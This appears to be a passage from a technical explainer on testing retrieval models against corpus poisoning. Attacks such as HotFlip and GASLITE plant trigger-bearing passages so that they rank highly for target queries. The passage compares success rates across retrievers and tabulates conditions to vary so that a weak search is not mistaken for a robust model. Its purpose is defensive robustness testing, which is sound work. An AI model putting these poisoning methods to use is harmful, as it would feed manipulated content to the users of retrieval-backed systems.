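Developers can also use the search as a routine test before release. *TROPT* provides a common implementation that they can rerun on each new retriever, with random search for models whose gradients they can't access. Its test plants the same ten passages with and without their triggers, which separates the trigger's effect from that of the accompanying text.

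### What does a failed search show?

A ranker may resist a search only because the search is too weak. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked one known query at a time, HotFlip got its passage into the top ten for every query on MiniLM but for only 35% of queries on E5. GASLITE succeeded for every query on both models, and on topic queries it found E5 easier to attack than MiniLM.

The same problem could affect the HotFlip results for newer retrievers. When the target was a single query, GASLITE succeeded every time on the small Qwen3 model, and on topic queries that model was about as vulnerable as the average retriever Ben-Tov and Sharif tested. Both goals are easier than reaching all users' queries, so these results don't contradict the low HotFlip rates, but they show that a search can attack the model successfully.

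A fair robustness test should vary the conditions that could make a search fail.

| What to vary | What a failure might otherwise mean |
|---|---|
| Search method, including one without gradients | The gradient pointed to the wrong tokens |
| Number of steps and candidates | The search stopped too early |
| Loss | The search concentrated on queries it couldn't win |
| Starting text and random seed | The run was unlucky |
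| Trigger length and position | The trigger had too little room or influence |
| Attacker's knowledge of the defence | The search never tried to get around it |

For dense retrievers, the shortcut that Ben-Tov and Sharif used to compare grouping methods can also help distinguish a weak search from a resistant model. It puts the ideal vector, the average of the target query embeddings, directly into the index. If this vector ranks high but the search fails, either the search is too weak or no text produces a vector close enough. If the ideal vector also fails, a better token search won't help with the same loss, although a different loss might. Running this test on GTE would help explain why HotFlip never succeeded against it.
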